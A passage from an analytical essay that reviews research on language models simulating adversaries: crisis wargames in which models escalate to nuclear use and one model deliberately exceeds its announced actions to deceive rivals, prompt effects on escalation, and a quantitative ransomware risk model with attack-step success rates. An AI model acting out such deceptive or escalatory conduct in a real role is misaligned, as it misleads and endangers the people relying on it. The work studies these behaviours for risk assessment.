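In *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior*, Na, Zhu and colleagues (2026) instead used data to choose which traits to include in a persona. They had a model read records of how people behaved in three kinds of economic game and score each person on traits suggested by earlier research. They kept the traits that made simulations more accurate, then tested them on new people playing under different rules.

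In the public-goods games, people decided how much to contribute to a shared fund. In the other games, they bargained in groups of three or chose how much money to request, with a payoff that depended on another player's choice. In the table, a crude reference with no information about people scores 0, and 100 is about as close as a second group of human players would come to the first.

| Information given to the model | Public goods | Bargaining | Money requests |
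|---|---|---|---|
| No profile | −1.0 | 40.5 | 12.2 |
| Best general-purpose personas | 18.6 | 50.8 | 37.1 |
| One selected trait | 65.5 | 77.5 | 73.5 |
| Every trait the records supported | 62.5 | 53.1 | 70.8 |

A single trait produced these large gains. For public goods, the most useful trait was how sharply a person cut contributions after others behaved badly. Adding all the other traits gave no clear benefit and made the bargaining simulations worse. One well-chosen fact about a gang's past behavior might therefore improve a simulation of it more than a page of biography would.

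Finding that fact requires records of what many people in similar situations did. Even then, the fact may not help in other situations. When Na and colleagues used the money-request profile to simulate public-goods games, the score fell to −68.0, far worse than with no profile. A profile built from ransom negotiations might help simulate other negotiations but worsen predictions about the gang's next target.

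The scores also describe whole populations. When the researchers checked the money requests separately for each set of payoffs, the model did better without a profile. It could match how often people made each request overall while predicting those requests under the wrong payoffs. Similarly, a simulation of ransomware gangs could correctly show how often they attack hospitals but not what they would do if hospitals stopped paying.

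## Language models in crisis games: resemblance to human players and forecasts of opponents

Few of the persona tests gave the model an opponent who was trying to beat it. In many crisis games, a model plays a government facing a rival and chooses from a list of actions ranging from diplomacy to war. An assessor could treat the model's moves as a sample of what people in that position would do, or ask the model to forecast the rival's next move. These uses need different evidence, because a model can play much as people do and still be unable to predict its opponent's next move.

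### Models compared with experts and students

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) is an early comparison of language models with human players in a crisis game. In the game, 48 teams totalling 214 national security experts advised the American president during a fictional confrontation with China near the Taiwan Strait. The teams first recommended rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second move, they planned a response after the weapon misfired and caused casualties among Chinese militia. The researchers then had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulate whole teams in the same game.

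The researchers compared how often human and simulated teams chose each of 21 actions. They found no statistically significant difference on 16 actions for GPT-3.5, 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. By that count, the oldest model most resembled the human teams, but the count gives every action equal weight. GPT-3.5 was also more likely than the other two models to fire on Chinese ships. With only 48 human teams, the experiment may have been too small to detect real differences on some of the 16 actions.

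The simulated teams were also oddly uniform. Describing all the members as "strict pacifists" or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference to any model's choices. The members hardly ever disagreed, even when the prompt stressed that they had to reach agreement through discussion. Lamparth and colleagues called this a "farcical harmony". The researchers expected more capable models to hold better discussions, so this is now mainly of historical interest.

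*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six newer models with MBA students at American universities. The students had played four simulations, about the Middle East, Taiwan, the Arctic and an American wildfire. Each group represented a country or an organisation and chose one economic, one security and one political action in every round, each from a list of three to six. The models received the same briefings and lists. The table shows how often each model chose the same action as the students.

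| Model | Round 1 (63 decisions) | Round 2 (45 decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 54% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53% | 26% |
| Mistral 3 | 48% | 16% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 46% | 33% |
| Qwen 3.5-Plus | 32% | 27% |
| Grok 4.1 | 25% | 23% |

Picking at random from three to six options would match the students' choices between 17% and 33% of the time. Four of the models did clearly better than that in the first round, but none did in the second. Solopova and colleagues suggest that the models and students began with similar rules of thumb and diverged as the situation became more complicated. Agreement may also have dropped because the second-round figures exclude the wildfire simulation, which had the highest agreement but only one round.

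The 54% match is hard to judge without knowing how often two groups of students would agree with each other. The number of decisions suggests that only one group played each role, so that rate is unknown. If it were 55%, Gemini would have resembled the students about as well as other students would, but if it were 90%, Gemini would have been a poor substitute for them.

The models' explanations are also a reason for caution. They focused on stability, coordination and reducing risk, with little adversarial reasoning, even though the roles included China and Russia. Yet all six models chose significantly more severe actions in the second round than in the first. An assessor who read only the explanations might therefore expect an opponent to act less severely than the model did in that role.

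### Getting the direction right and the level wrong

A simulation can be useful without matching individual choices if it reacts to changes as people do. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, tested this with three foreign-policy experiments whose human results appeared in 2022:

- Participants chose between responses to an epidemic, described in terms of either lives saved or lives lost.
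- Participants judged whether a harmful military incident was deliberate, with the number of deaths varied.
- Participants evaluated the same proposal with different information about who had written it.

Some participants had decided alone, while others had discussed the problem in groups of equals or advised a leader who made the decision. The researchers recreated 406 groups of equals and 365 groups with leaders, using a separate GPT-4o agent for each member. Across the three tasks and two kinds of group, the change moved the human and simulated groups in the same direction in five of six comparisons. In four of those five, the human and simulated results also agreed on whether the effect was statistically significant.

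This evidence is encouraging but limited. Coin tosses would get at least five of the six comparisons right about 11% of the time, and the six come from only three tasks. The finding that people are more willing to gamble when a choice is described as a loss is also among the best known in psychology, so GPT-4o may have learned the answer from its training data.

A small calculation shows how a model can get a direction right and a level wrong. Suppose that real ransomware gangs would attack 60% of suitable hospitals that have paid before and 45% of those that publicly refuse to pay. A model playing the gangs is too cautious and gives 25% and 10%. Both figures are 35 points too low, but the error disappears when the assessor subtracts one from the other:

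60 − 45 = 15 points, and 25 − 10 = 15 points.

She would correctly conclude that refusing to pay deters attacks, and she would get the size of the effect right, but she would badly underestimate how many hospitals will be attacked. The errors cancel only if the model is equally cautious in both cases. If it gave 25% and 20%, she would still get the direction right, but the effect would appear to be a third of its true size. If it declined to attack any hospital, she would see no effect.

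The effects in GPT-4o's simulations were often the wrong size too. Zhu and colleagues could correct them by measuring the gap between simulated and human results in part of the human data and subtracting it. With a quarter of the data on individuals, this reduced the typical error from 0.224 to 0.112. But most of that improvement came from the human data. In a separate comparison, the best combination of human and simulated results had an average error of about 0.085, against 0.086 for the same amount of human data alone. When the human sample was unrepresentative, adding simulated results worsened the estimate more often than it improved it. Anyone simulating a secret group has no human results with which to make the correction.

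The simulation was least informative about who reacts most strongly. The researchers tested whether personal characteristics changed people's reactions in each experiment, checking 108 pairings of characteristic and experiment. They found six significant patterns among the human participants and eleven among the simulated ones, with none in common. A simulation like this would give little help to an assessor who wants to know how one unusual gang differs from the average.

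### Agreeing with a stand-in

Even if a model matched these participants perfectly, that would not show that it chooses as an adversary would. Lamparth's experts played American officials, and the game's designers scripted China's behaviour. In the Arctic simulation, students at American universities decided what Russia and China would do. If a model makes the same choices as the students, both may be relying on the same American assumptions about Russia.

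A model that matched the students exactly could replace them cheaply and would be as accurate as they are. That might still be useful, since Green and Armstrong's role-playing students often predicted real decisions. But nobody has compared what the students in the Arctic simulation did with what Moscow did, so we can't infer the model's accuracy from its similarity to them.

### Forecasts in 21 nuclear crises

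An assessor could also ask the model to predict its opponent. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) recorded hundreds of such predictions. He had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games.

Each turn, a model first assessed the situation and forecast the opponent's next action. It then announced an intention and privately chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, so each forecast was recorded before the model could see what its opponent did.

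The models chose from 30 actions described in words. Payne gave each action a numerical score that the models never saw. Complete surrender scores −95, all-out conventional war 100, a limited nuclear strike 450 and full strategic nuclear war 1,000. In the table, a positive bias means that opponents were more aggressive than the model had forecast.

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Mean absolute error | Bias | Within 50 points | Too low by at least 200 points |
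|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | About 190 | 85 | −6 | 66% | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | About 280 | 97 | +43 | 59% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | About 180 | 149 | −55 | 51% | 8% |

Payne discusses the errors of 85, 97 and 149 points as results from games without a deadline. But the table contains about 650 forecasts, two for each of the tournament's 329 turns, so the figures appear to cover all 21 games.

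Payne calls the models generally accurate, but this is difficult to judge from these numbers because the steps on his scale are very uneven. A prediction of formal protests (3) is within 50 points when the opponent chooses border incursions (50), and so is a prediction of a full-scale conventional assault (80) when the opponent announces that it is considering nuclear weapons (125). He also doesn't report how well a simple rule would have done, such as predicting that the opponent will repeat its last action.

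Some forecasters also had more predictable opponents than others. GPT-5.2's game against itself lasted 40 turns, and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling. That game supplied about 80 of its 280 forecasts and probably made them look more accurate on average. Opponent difficulty explains less of Gemini's error, which was the largest even though Gemini mostly played Claude and GPT-5.2, whose actions matched their announcements more than 70% of the time.

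### When the deadline arrived

Twelve of the games had a deadline after 12 to 20 turns, and the other nine could run for up to 40. GPT-5.2's median peak on the scale was 175 in games without a deadline and 900 in games with one. Against other models, it lost all four games without a deadline but won six of the eight with one.

GPT-5.2's rivals sometimes failed to predict the change. In one 12-turn game, Claude was close to winning on turn 11. It wrote that GPT-5.2's failure to carry out an earlier nuclear threat suggested its resolve "may be cracking", and forecast a nuclear demonstration (250). GPT-5.2 instead threatened a strategic strike on major cities (850) and won. In another game, Gemini forecast all-out conventional war (100), but GPT-5.2 chose a campaign of several tactical nuclear strikes (725). In a third, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's repeated empty threats might hide a real attack,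 but forecast one more ordinary threat (350). GPT-5.2 prepared a strategic strike and issued a final warning (950).

In these games, the forecasters expected the opponent to show the same restraint as before, even after the reasons for it had gone. American analysts made a similar mistake about India's new government in 1998. A ransomware gang that has always accepted long negotiations may behave differently when its leader learns that the police are about to arrest him.

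These examples show that the models could be badly wrong at the decisive moment, but not how often, because Payne chose them for being striking and doesn't give separate error rates for games with deadlines. The games with and without deadlines also differed in more than the time limit. In one deadline scenario, players were told that whoever struck first would probably survive and dominate, which is a strong reason to attack on any turn. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story.

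### Projecting onto the opponent

Payne also found signs of mirror-imaging. GPT-5.2 usually did what it had announced. When Claude repeatedly went further than announced, GPT-5.2 attributed this to "poor self-calibration". But Claude followed a pattern, keeping to its announcements in 84% of low-level moves and exceeding them in 70% of moves in the middle of the scale and 60% of those near the top. Payne concludes that GPT-5.2 had projected its own reasoning onto a rival that was deceiving it on purpose.

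The forecasting biases partly support the idea that models project their own behavior onto opponents. GPT-5.2, the most restrained model in games without deadlines, expected its opponents to be milder than they were. Gemini played aggressively and expected too much aggression. However, Claude's forecasts had almost no bias, even though its average move was at least as aggressive as Gemini's. Payne could test projection directly by putting each model in its rival's position at the same point in the game. If GPT-5.2's forecasts of Claude's moves were closer to what GPT-5.2 chose in Claude's position than to what Claude chose, projection would be a much better explanation than ordinary error.

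### Nuclear threats and nuclear use

Two 95% figures describe how violent these games were, and they are easy to confuse. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) refers to signalling in its headline but quotes Payne as saying that tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95% of games. His paper contains both figures. They could both be right, since 95% means 20 of the 21 games, but the first counts games in which both sides signalled, while the second counts games in which at least one side reached 450 on the scale.

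The paper's figures for each model are more informative. Every model took part 14 times, counting both sides of its game against itself.

| Highest level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling or above (125+) | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Limited nuclear use or above (450+) | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Strategic nuclear threat or above (850+) | 64% | 29% | 36% |
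| Strategic nuclear war (1,000) | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Even the second row may overstate actual nuclear use, because it includes players that threatened a strategic strike (850 or 950) without having fired a nuclear weapon. The last row overstates how often models chose full-scale nuclear war. Payne's program sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one to simulate accidents. This produced both of GPT-5.2's full-scale wars, after the model had chosen 725 and 950. Only Gemini chose full-scale nuclear war, and it did so once.

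The rules probably account for some of the aggression, as in a human wargame. Each turn, the side that took the more escalatory action generally gained territory, and a large enough territorial lead won the game.

The list of moves included eight ways to back down, from a symbolic concession to surrender, and no model chose any of them in any game. This is more revealing than the nuclear moves the models did choose. Khrushchev withdrew his missiles from Cuba, so a simulation loosely based on his era leaves out something important if nobody ever concedes. Payne also found that opponents seldom de-escalated after a nuclear threat. This doesn't show that threats fail against real leaders, because the models apparently weren't prepared to make concessions at all.

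### Hide-and-seek with an opponent whose beliefs are known

In Payne's games, a model could win by escalating further than its rival without understanding that rival. Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, used a much simpler game in which they could score understanding separately from winning. In each of 50 rounds, one player hides in one of two places and the other looks in one of them. The seeker gains a point for finding the hider and loses a point otherwise, and the hider's score is the reverse.

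The opponents were computer programs with known rules. Some followed simple habits, such as repeating a move that had just won. Others learned from earlier rounds to estimate the player's next move, and the most sophisticated of those in the main tests also modelled how the player was learning about them. The researchers could look up a program's exact belief about the player and the exact probability of its next move, which is impossible with a human opponent.

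Suppose the program will hide on the left with probability 0.6. A seeker who forecasts 0.55 should look left, and so should one who forecasts 0.99. Both can expect to gain 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points in that round. But the squared errors of their forecasts are very different:

(0.55 − 0.6)² = 0.0025 and (0.99 − 0.6)² = 0.1521.

Winning therefore shows at most that a player's forecasts tend to fall on the correct side of 50%. A player might also win by exploiting an opponent's simple habit without considering what the opponent believes.

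In the experiments, a model could improve at the game and still forecast its opponents poorly. Training on examples of good moves raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, from −13.5 to +2.3 as a seeker against one of the more sophisticated programs. A version with similar training, which also played better than before, forecast opponents' moves in six short recorded games. Its mean squared error was 0.131, worse than the 0.052 it would have scored by always answering 50%.

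Xie and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4, a far more capable model. They gave it records of games and asked it to estimate what the opponent believed about the player's next move, then choose its own move. It picked the best move in 66.7% of 54 decisions, compared with 50% for guessing. When they replaced its estimates with the opponent's true beliefs, the figure rose to 96.3%.

GPT-5.4's main difficulty was inferring those beliefs from the history. In a larger test, its estimates of them had a mean squared error of 0.027, about twice the 0.013 it would have got by always answering 50%. Asking it to state the opponent's belief before forecasting the opponent's move did not reliably improve the forecast. When the researchers supplied the program's exact rules, GPT-5.4 calculated nearly all of the probabilities correctly, so arithmetic wasn't the main problem.

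The jump to 96.3% is less impressive than it sounds, because the true belief nearly reveals the answer. A hider who expects the player to look left will tend to go right. The 54 decisions also came from only six recorded games. A model that struggles to infer an artificial program's beliefs might do better with people, because its training data contains far more about them.

Still, the result fits the experiment with couples, in which asking worked much better than imagining. If investigators learn from intercepted messages that a gang believes a hospital has no usable backups, a model may predict well what the gang will do next. It is less likely to infer that belief from a list of the gang's past attacks.

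### How the prompt changes escalation

Changing the prompt, sometimes by a single sentence, can make a simulated government much more or less aggressive. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) simulated a dispute over Greenland, and all eight models escalated more when the prompt primed them for coercion. Prompts that emphasised norms greatly reduced escalation. Three other experiments measured the effects of more specific changes.

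Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, wrote 76 crisis scenarios about an unnamed nuclear power and filled in the names of different countries. They asked eight models for advice, repeating every prompt five times, and counted how often the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons. Each model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers. In some versions, they added that the country's survival was at stake and mentioned a nuclear strike as a possible response.

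In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) changed the language instead. Nine models advised a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a fictional contest against a rival that could not retaliate, and a nuclear attack guaranteed victory. The two sides were level in the "balanced" version, while the model's side was already winning in the "dominant" version.

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) had a small model, Mistral-7B, play eight countries over 14 simulated days. They scored each country's actions, tried extra instructions, and lowered the model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are.

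| Change | Measure | Before | After | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea instead of the United States | Nuclear threat or use, average of eight models | 10% | 31% | Jensen and colleagues |
| Japanese prompt instead of English | Launches by Claude Sonnet 4.6, balanced version | 93% | 17% | Touchent |
| Added instruction to reason in English | Launches by Claude Sonnet 4.6, dominant version, English prompt | 40% | 93% | Touchent |
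| Added request to think about de-escalation | Average escalation score | 6.37 | 2.76 | Elbaum and Panter |
| Temperature lowered from 1 to 0.01 | Average escalation score | 6.37 | 3.33 | Elbaum and Panter |

Some changes have smaller effects. The sentences about survival and a strategic nuclear strike changed the rate of nuclear threats and use by between −1.3 and +8.3 points, depending on the model. In Touchent's game, five of the nine models launched in most runs regardless of language, so they showed little restraint that a different prompt could strengthen or weaken.

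A real government would probably act differently if its survival were at stake, so a simulation must be sensitive to such stakes to be useful. But when the answer changes because of a detail that could not affect the adversary, such as the model's temperature setting, that change comes from the model and the prompt.

The effect of the country names is harder to interpret. A quarter of the explanations that Jensen and colleagues reviewed with China in the role mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first, so the models were drawing on real doctrine at least some of the time. North Korea's high figure of 31% could likewise reflect its actual policy, or just its reputation in English-language news. The researchers had no human answers to compare with and don't claim to know which differences are appropriate. An assessor who treats the figure as a finding about North Korea may be repeating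 a stereotype she already held.

Touchent's results don't suggest that a model takes on the outlook of a language's speakers when it is questioned in that language. In the dominant version, switching from English to French cut Claude Sonnet 4.6's launch rate from 40% to zero but raised Gemini Pro 3.1's from 53% to 100%. These opposite shifts can't both reflect a French view of nuclear war. So if Viktor's gang speaks Russian, questioning the model in Russian won't necessarily represent the gang more faithfully.

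Asking the same question repeatedly is better than asking once, but it does not solve the problem. In Jensen and colleagues' crisis scenarios, all five answers to an identical prompt agreed only 43% of the time. For 24% of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Suppose the assessor asks Viktor for his next target 20 times and he names a hospital 18 times. The 90% is only how often this model gives that answer to this prompt. If she rewords the prompt without changing the facts and he names a hospital 8 times out of 20, she has no good reason to prefer either figure, and neither is the probability that a real gang will attack a hospital.

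A more consistent model isn't necessarily a better guide. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most consistent answers in the crisis scenarios, but it also recommended nuclear use most often. The fixed list of answers can also hide disagreement. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of prompts, the models chose it in 12 of 64 answers about crises and 14 of 24 about arms control. All 14 of those arms-control answers proposed cooperating on certain conditions, which the original list had left out.

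Elbaum and Panter conclude from their experiment that if fewer than 50 extra words in a prompt can more than halve escalation, officials can easily make an AI adviser safer, and calls to restrict such advisers are premature. They tested only one small model, but the argument is reasonable for an adviser, whose behaviour its users are entitled to shape. The same result is a reason not to use the model to play an enemy, because officials can write a prompt that produces whichever adversary they expect, cautious or aggressive.

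## From an imagined attacker to an AI risk estimate

A company deciding whether to release an AI model needs to estimate how much harm attackers would do with it, and a simulated criminal's choice of target doesn't provide that estimate. Risk modellers calculate the harm from several quantities that they estimate separately, such as how many gangs exist and how often each one attacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, published in December 2025 by SaferAI and researchers from other institutions, does this for nine kinds of cyber attack. They range from an amateur redirecting invoice payments to a state agency stealing missile designs. The researchers explain one of the models, about ransomware gangs, in enough detail for a reader to check almost every number.

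### One kind of gang in numbers

The typical gang in this model has about ten members and $1 million. It is an affiliate, meaning it uses ransomware supplied by a larger criminal business and gives that business a share of each ransom. It gets in through a known flaw in the victim's website or an internet-connected device. It then copies the victim's data, encrypts the originals, and demands money both to unlock the files and to keep the copies private. Its victims are companies with 75 to 250 employees and revenue of $10 million to $50 million.

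Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, define risk as how often attacks begin, multiplied by the chance that an attack succeeds and the harm it then does. The cyber models split the first part in two:

harm per year = number of gangs × attempts per gang × chance of success × harm per success

SaferAI's team first estimated the harm without any useful help from AI. The researchers assumed that there were 700 affiliates worldwide and that 200 of them were gangs of about ten people. They then assumed that 40% of those gangs go after companies of this size, that 40% of the remainder both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of what is left break in through software flaws:

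200 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.29 ≈ 9, which they rounded to 10.

None of these shares comes from a count of gangs. The 29%, for example, is a share of attacks, and one gang may break in by several methods. The second 40% also conflicts with other sources, which found data theft in 83% to 96% of ransomware cases. Those higher figures aren't necessarily better, because theft alone isn't the same as theft plus encryption. But using 83% would give 19 gangs and roughly double the final estimate.

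To find out how many attacks a gang attempts in a year, the team made three calculations:

- Six members working full time could start about six attacks a week. The researchers thought a small gang would struggle to manage that many, so they halved the figure, which gives about 150 a year.
- Criminals seem to complete three or four attacks per person per year. If one attempt in ten succeeds, a gang of ten makes about 350 attempts.
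- A gang might need about one paid ransom a month to stay motivated. If one attempt in ten succeeds and 30% of those victims pay, that takes 400 attempts.

They settled on 200. The third calculation relies entirely on perspective taking, since nobody asked a gang what keeps it motivated. The second depends on the word "affiliate", which is ambiguous. Some of its evidence counts successful attacks per affiliate of LockBit, once the leading ransomware business, but elsewhere the model treats an affiliate as a whole gang. If three or four successes a year belong to a gang rather than to each member, the same calculation gives 35 attempts instead of 350. The convictions of two LockBit affiliates, who had each carried out at least 12 attacks in two or three years, support the higher figure, though the people police catch may be unusually active.

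The team then estimated the chance that each step of an attack succeeds, assuming the previous step had succeeded. It treated the preparations as certain to succeed.

| Step | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Break in through the flaw | 60% |
| Run malicious code | 50% |
| Gain administrator rights | 70% |
| Find the important systems and files | 85% |
| Spread to other machines | 65% |
| Gather the data | 90% |
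| Keep control from outside | 90% |
| Copy the data out | 85% |
| Encrypt files and disable backups | 80% |

Multiplying these together gives 6.4%. A successful attack costs the victim about $0.8 million, made up of $650,000 for recovery and an average of $165,000 in ransom, because about 30% of victims pay and those who do pay about $550,000. The total is therefore

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year.

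### Which numbers depend on what the attacker wants

Testers with a gang's tools and skills could measure some parts of the estimate, such as how often an intruder gets administrator rights, but SaferAI's team used surveys and judgment instead. Other parts depend on what the gangs want.

| Part of the estimate | Value without AI | What someone has to judge about the attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of gangs | 10 | Whether they prefer companies of this size and this kind of attack |
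| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | How hard they work, how much risk they accept and how much money they want |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | Very little, once their skills and tools are known |
| Harm per success | $0.8 million | How ruthless their threats are (the rest depends mostly on the victim) |

The parts that depend on attackers' choices are also among the most uncertain. The researchers thought there might be anywhere from one to 40 such gangs. If nothing else changes, the total ranges from about $10 million to $410 million. The least certain technical step, running malicious code, has a range of 20% to 90%, which moves the total only from $41 million to $184 million.

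Security experts who later discussed this model had the same difficulty. They agreed that a strong AI could save a gang a lot of technical work, but some asked whether the gang would want to attack more often if that made it easier to catch. According to the summary of their discussion, this was hard to take into account. Some also doubted that AI would bring in many new gangs, because the main barrier isn't technical. LockBit demanded a deposit of one bitcoin from new affiliates, and victims are less likely to take a gang's threats seriously if it has no reputation. Others worried about nastier attacks, such as threats to harm a hospital's patients, which depend on what a gang is willing to do as well as what it can do.

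The model also treats the parts as independent. A critic commenting on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, the team's online summary of its work, objected that the number of attacks could soar if they became very profitable, while victims who were losing too much money would improve their defences. If AI doubles the chance of success to 12.8%, the model doubles its estimate of the harm to about $205 million. But if the extra profit also attracts twice as many gangs, the harm reaches $410 million, and if companies respond with better backups, it may hardly rise.

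The researchers agreed that this was probably the biggest weakness of their models. They could add links between the parts, but experts would then have to estimate the strength of each link, and poor estimates might make the models worse. The critic would rather ask experts directly how much damage they expect, which lets the experts consider whatever seems important to them. The researchers replied that experts answering such a broad question may picture different scenarios without realising it. They would like to try both methods and compare the results, which seems sensible because nobody has shown which is more accurate for AI misuse.

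Attacks that nobody has tried pose a different problem. If no amateur has ever attacked a uranium processing plant, the model starts with zero attackers and zero attempts, and multiplying those numbers by anything still gives zero. Someone has to invent the starting numbers, which depend entirely on what amateurs would want to do once they had the AI.

### How errors build up

Suppose an attack has five necessary steps, and an analyst gives each a 50% chance of success. A colleague who gives each step 60% will probably feel that they more or less agree. But their estimates for the whole attack are

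0.5⁵ = 3.1% and 0.6⁵ = 7.8%.

The second estimate is two and a half times the first. An error in the number of attempts affects the result more directly, because it multiplies the result by the same factor. The next table assumes that ten gangs each make either 200 or 500 attempts a year and that each success causes $0.8 million of harm. SaferAI's team considered 500 a plausible upper limit.

| Chance of each step | 200 attempts per gang | 500 attempts per gang |
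|---|---|---|
| 50% | 63 successes, $50 million | 156 successes, $125 million |
| 60% | 156 successes, $124 million | 389 successes, $311 million |

Two modest disagreements have produced a sixfold difference. So an analyst who wrongly assumes criminals work as steadily as she does could distort the total as much as one who misjudges every technical step.

Errors in different directions partly cancel out. If the analyst should have given three steps 60% and two steps 40%, the correct answer is 3.5%, close to her 3.1%. A mistake that affects every step in the same way, such as imagining a gang that is too competent, is more dangerous. Adding more steps doesn't correct it, but does make the estimate look more careful.

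Averages can mislead too. Suppose half of all gangs are experts with a 90% chance at every step, and the rest are beginners with a 10% chance. Multiplying the average chance at each step, 50%, gives an overall success rate of 3.1%. The actual rate is about 30%, because the experts succeed 59% of the time and the beginners almost never. SaferAI's team partly guards against this by asking for the chance of each step given that the previous one worked, since the gangs that get that far will mostly be the better ones. This works only if the people answering remember to picture a better gang at each step.

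The researchers don't recommend using their exact figures for decisions. They compare their work to a 1975 study of American nuclear reactors, whose probabilities drew so much criticism that the regulator partly rejected them. The study nevertheless found that seemingly minor faults added more to the danger than the dramatic failures regulators had worried about, and four years later such faults led to the accident at Three Mile Island. A risk model can similarly show which assumption matters most, such as the number of gangs in the ransomware estimate, even if its total is wrong.

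### Nine experts estimate the effect of AI

To estimate uplift, SaferAI's team asked cybersecurity experts how each part of the model would change if the gang had an AI that could solve problems up to a certain difficulty. The problems came from Cybench, a benchmark of hacking competition tasks, and BountyBench, which uses real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. The team assumed that an AI able to solve one problem could also solve all the easier ones, which isn't always true.

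The researchers approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each had to consider 50 cases, covering ten parts of the ransomware model at five levels of difficulty. For each case, the expert gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and a level of confidence that the truth lay between those two limits. The experts then met online to discuss their reasons and answered again. This is a version of the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates separately, see one another's arguments and revise.

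Some answers were odd, which is understandable given the amount of work. One expert's figure for a gang using AI was a third of the figure without AI, apparently because the expert had overlooked the starting value. Another gave the same answer at every level of difficulty. The researchers also checked whether experts who disagreed with the group expressed more uncertainty. The correlation between an expert's distance from the average and the width of their range varied from 0.08 to 0.8, so some experts adjusted their confidence sensibly and others hardly did.

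The benchmarks suited some questions better than others. Finding a flaw in a web application is close to what a gang does when it breaks in, but for ransom negotiations, the experts had to reason from problems about cryptography and hacking, and many found this hard. The team concedes that neither benchmark is ideal for that step.

The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of gangs, than about probabilities. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while one expert can expect twice as many gangs and another ten times as many.

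### Personas that judge attackers

The human experts covered only one of the nine models. For the other eight, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 with five personas: a defensive security specialist, a malware analyst, an AI security researcher, a threat intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. A human expert then reviewed the results for implausible values.

With these personas, the model plays a security expert judging what criminals can do, rather than a criminal deciding whom to attack, like Viktor, the imaginary gang member. The estimate depends on two imagined people, the expert and the criminal the expert has in mind, so evidence about how well models portray villains is little help in judging it. Even a flawless imitation of a security expert would be only as accurate as the expert.

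The researchers compared the personas with the human experts on the ransomware model. For probabilities, the simulated estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. For quantities, they were up to 70% lower. These differences multiply, so if the personas expect half as many gangs, half as many attempts and half as much damage, their total is an eighth of the human one. In some cases, the human experts' estimate of the total increase in risk was more than ten times the personas' estimate.

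The personas' descriptions may have contributed to the low estimates. Each includes a line about the expert's bias. The defensive specialist makes "conservative estimates on attacker capabilities", and the compliance officer is "risk-averse" and strongly emphasizes how well security controls work. The team didn't report results without those lines, so it's unclear whether the low estimates came from the model or the instructions. The five personas also agreed with one another more than the human experts did, as might be expected when one model plays them all.

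With the AI available in October 2025, the estimated risk rose in seven of the nine models. It fell in the other two, ransomware against large companies and espionage by a leading state. There, the personas reasoned that AI tools would hinder or mislead skilled attackers. The seven increases are weaker evidence than they seem, because the researchers had left out scenarios in which they expected AI to make little difference.

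The fall was also partly an accident of arithmetic. For quantities, the team calculated the average from the lowest value, the most likely value and the highest value as

average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6.

Suppose that without AI there are most likely 10 gangs, but possibly as few as 1 or as many as 40. The weighted average is (1 + 4 × 10 + 40) / 6 = 13.5. A persona predicts that AI will raise the most likely number to 11, with a range of 8 to 14, which gives an average of 11. Although the persona predicted more gangs, the average in the model falls because the range leaves out the possibility of 40. The researchers noticed that the personas often gave ranges that were too narrow.

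### Agreement with experts and accuracy

In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) tested simulated experts on questions with known answers. (Fritz also worked on the SaferAI report.) They gave panels of five personas the scores of various AI agents on three cybersecurity benchmarks, held back one score and asked the panels to predict it. With GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1 playing the experts, predictions correlated with the true scores at 0.91 to 0.98, and the average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. Predicting the average of the other scores gave errors of 12 to 20 points.

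When the researchers hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, the panels lost most of their ability to tell strong agents from weak ones. On two of the benchmarks, the correlation became negative. This suggests that the panels had used real knowledge about the agents, not just patterns in the numbers. They were less good at judging their own uncertainty, since the ranges they gave contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

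This is good evidence that language models can predict how AI systems will score on hacking tests. But those scores are published and have a fixed scale, and a similar agent's score is often a useful guide. A forecast of how many gangs will adopt a new kind of attack has none of these advantages.

Lorenz and Fritz also repeated three studies of human experts, including the one on ransomware, and the simulated panels agreed with the human ones on most questions. The largest gaps were in distant forecasts and quantities with no upper limit. Lorenz and Fritz read the panels' reasons and traced one gap in the ransomware study to an ambiguous question. The gap closed after they reworded it. Being able to repeat a study so cheaply is useful, but when researchers reword a question because the answers differed, the later agreement is weaker evidence than if they had chosen the wording beforehand.

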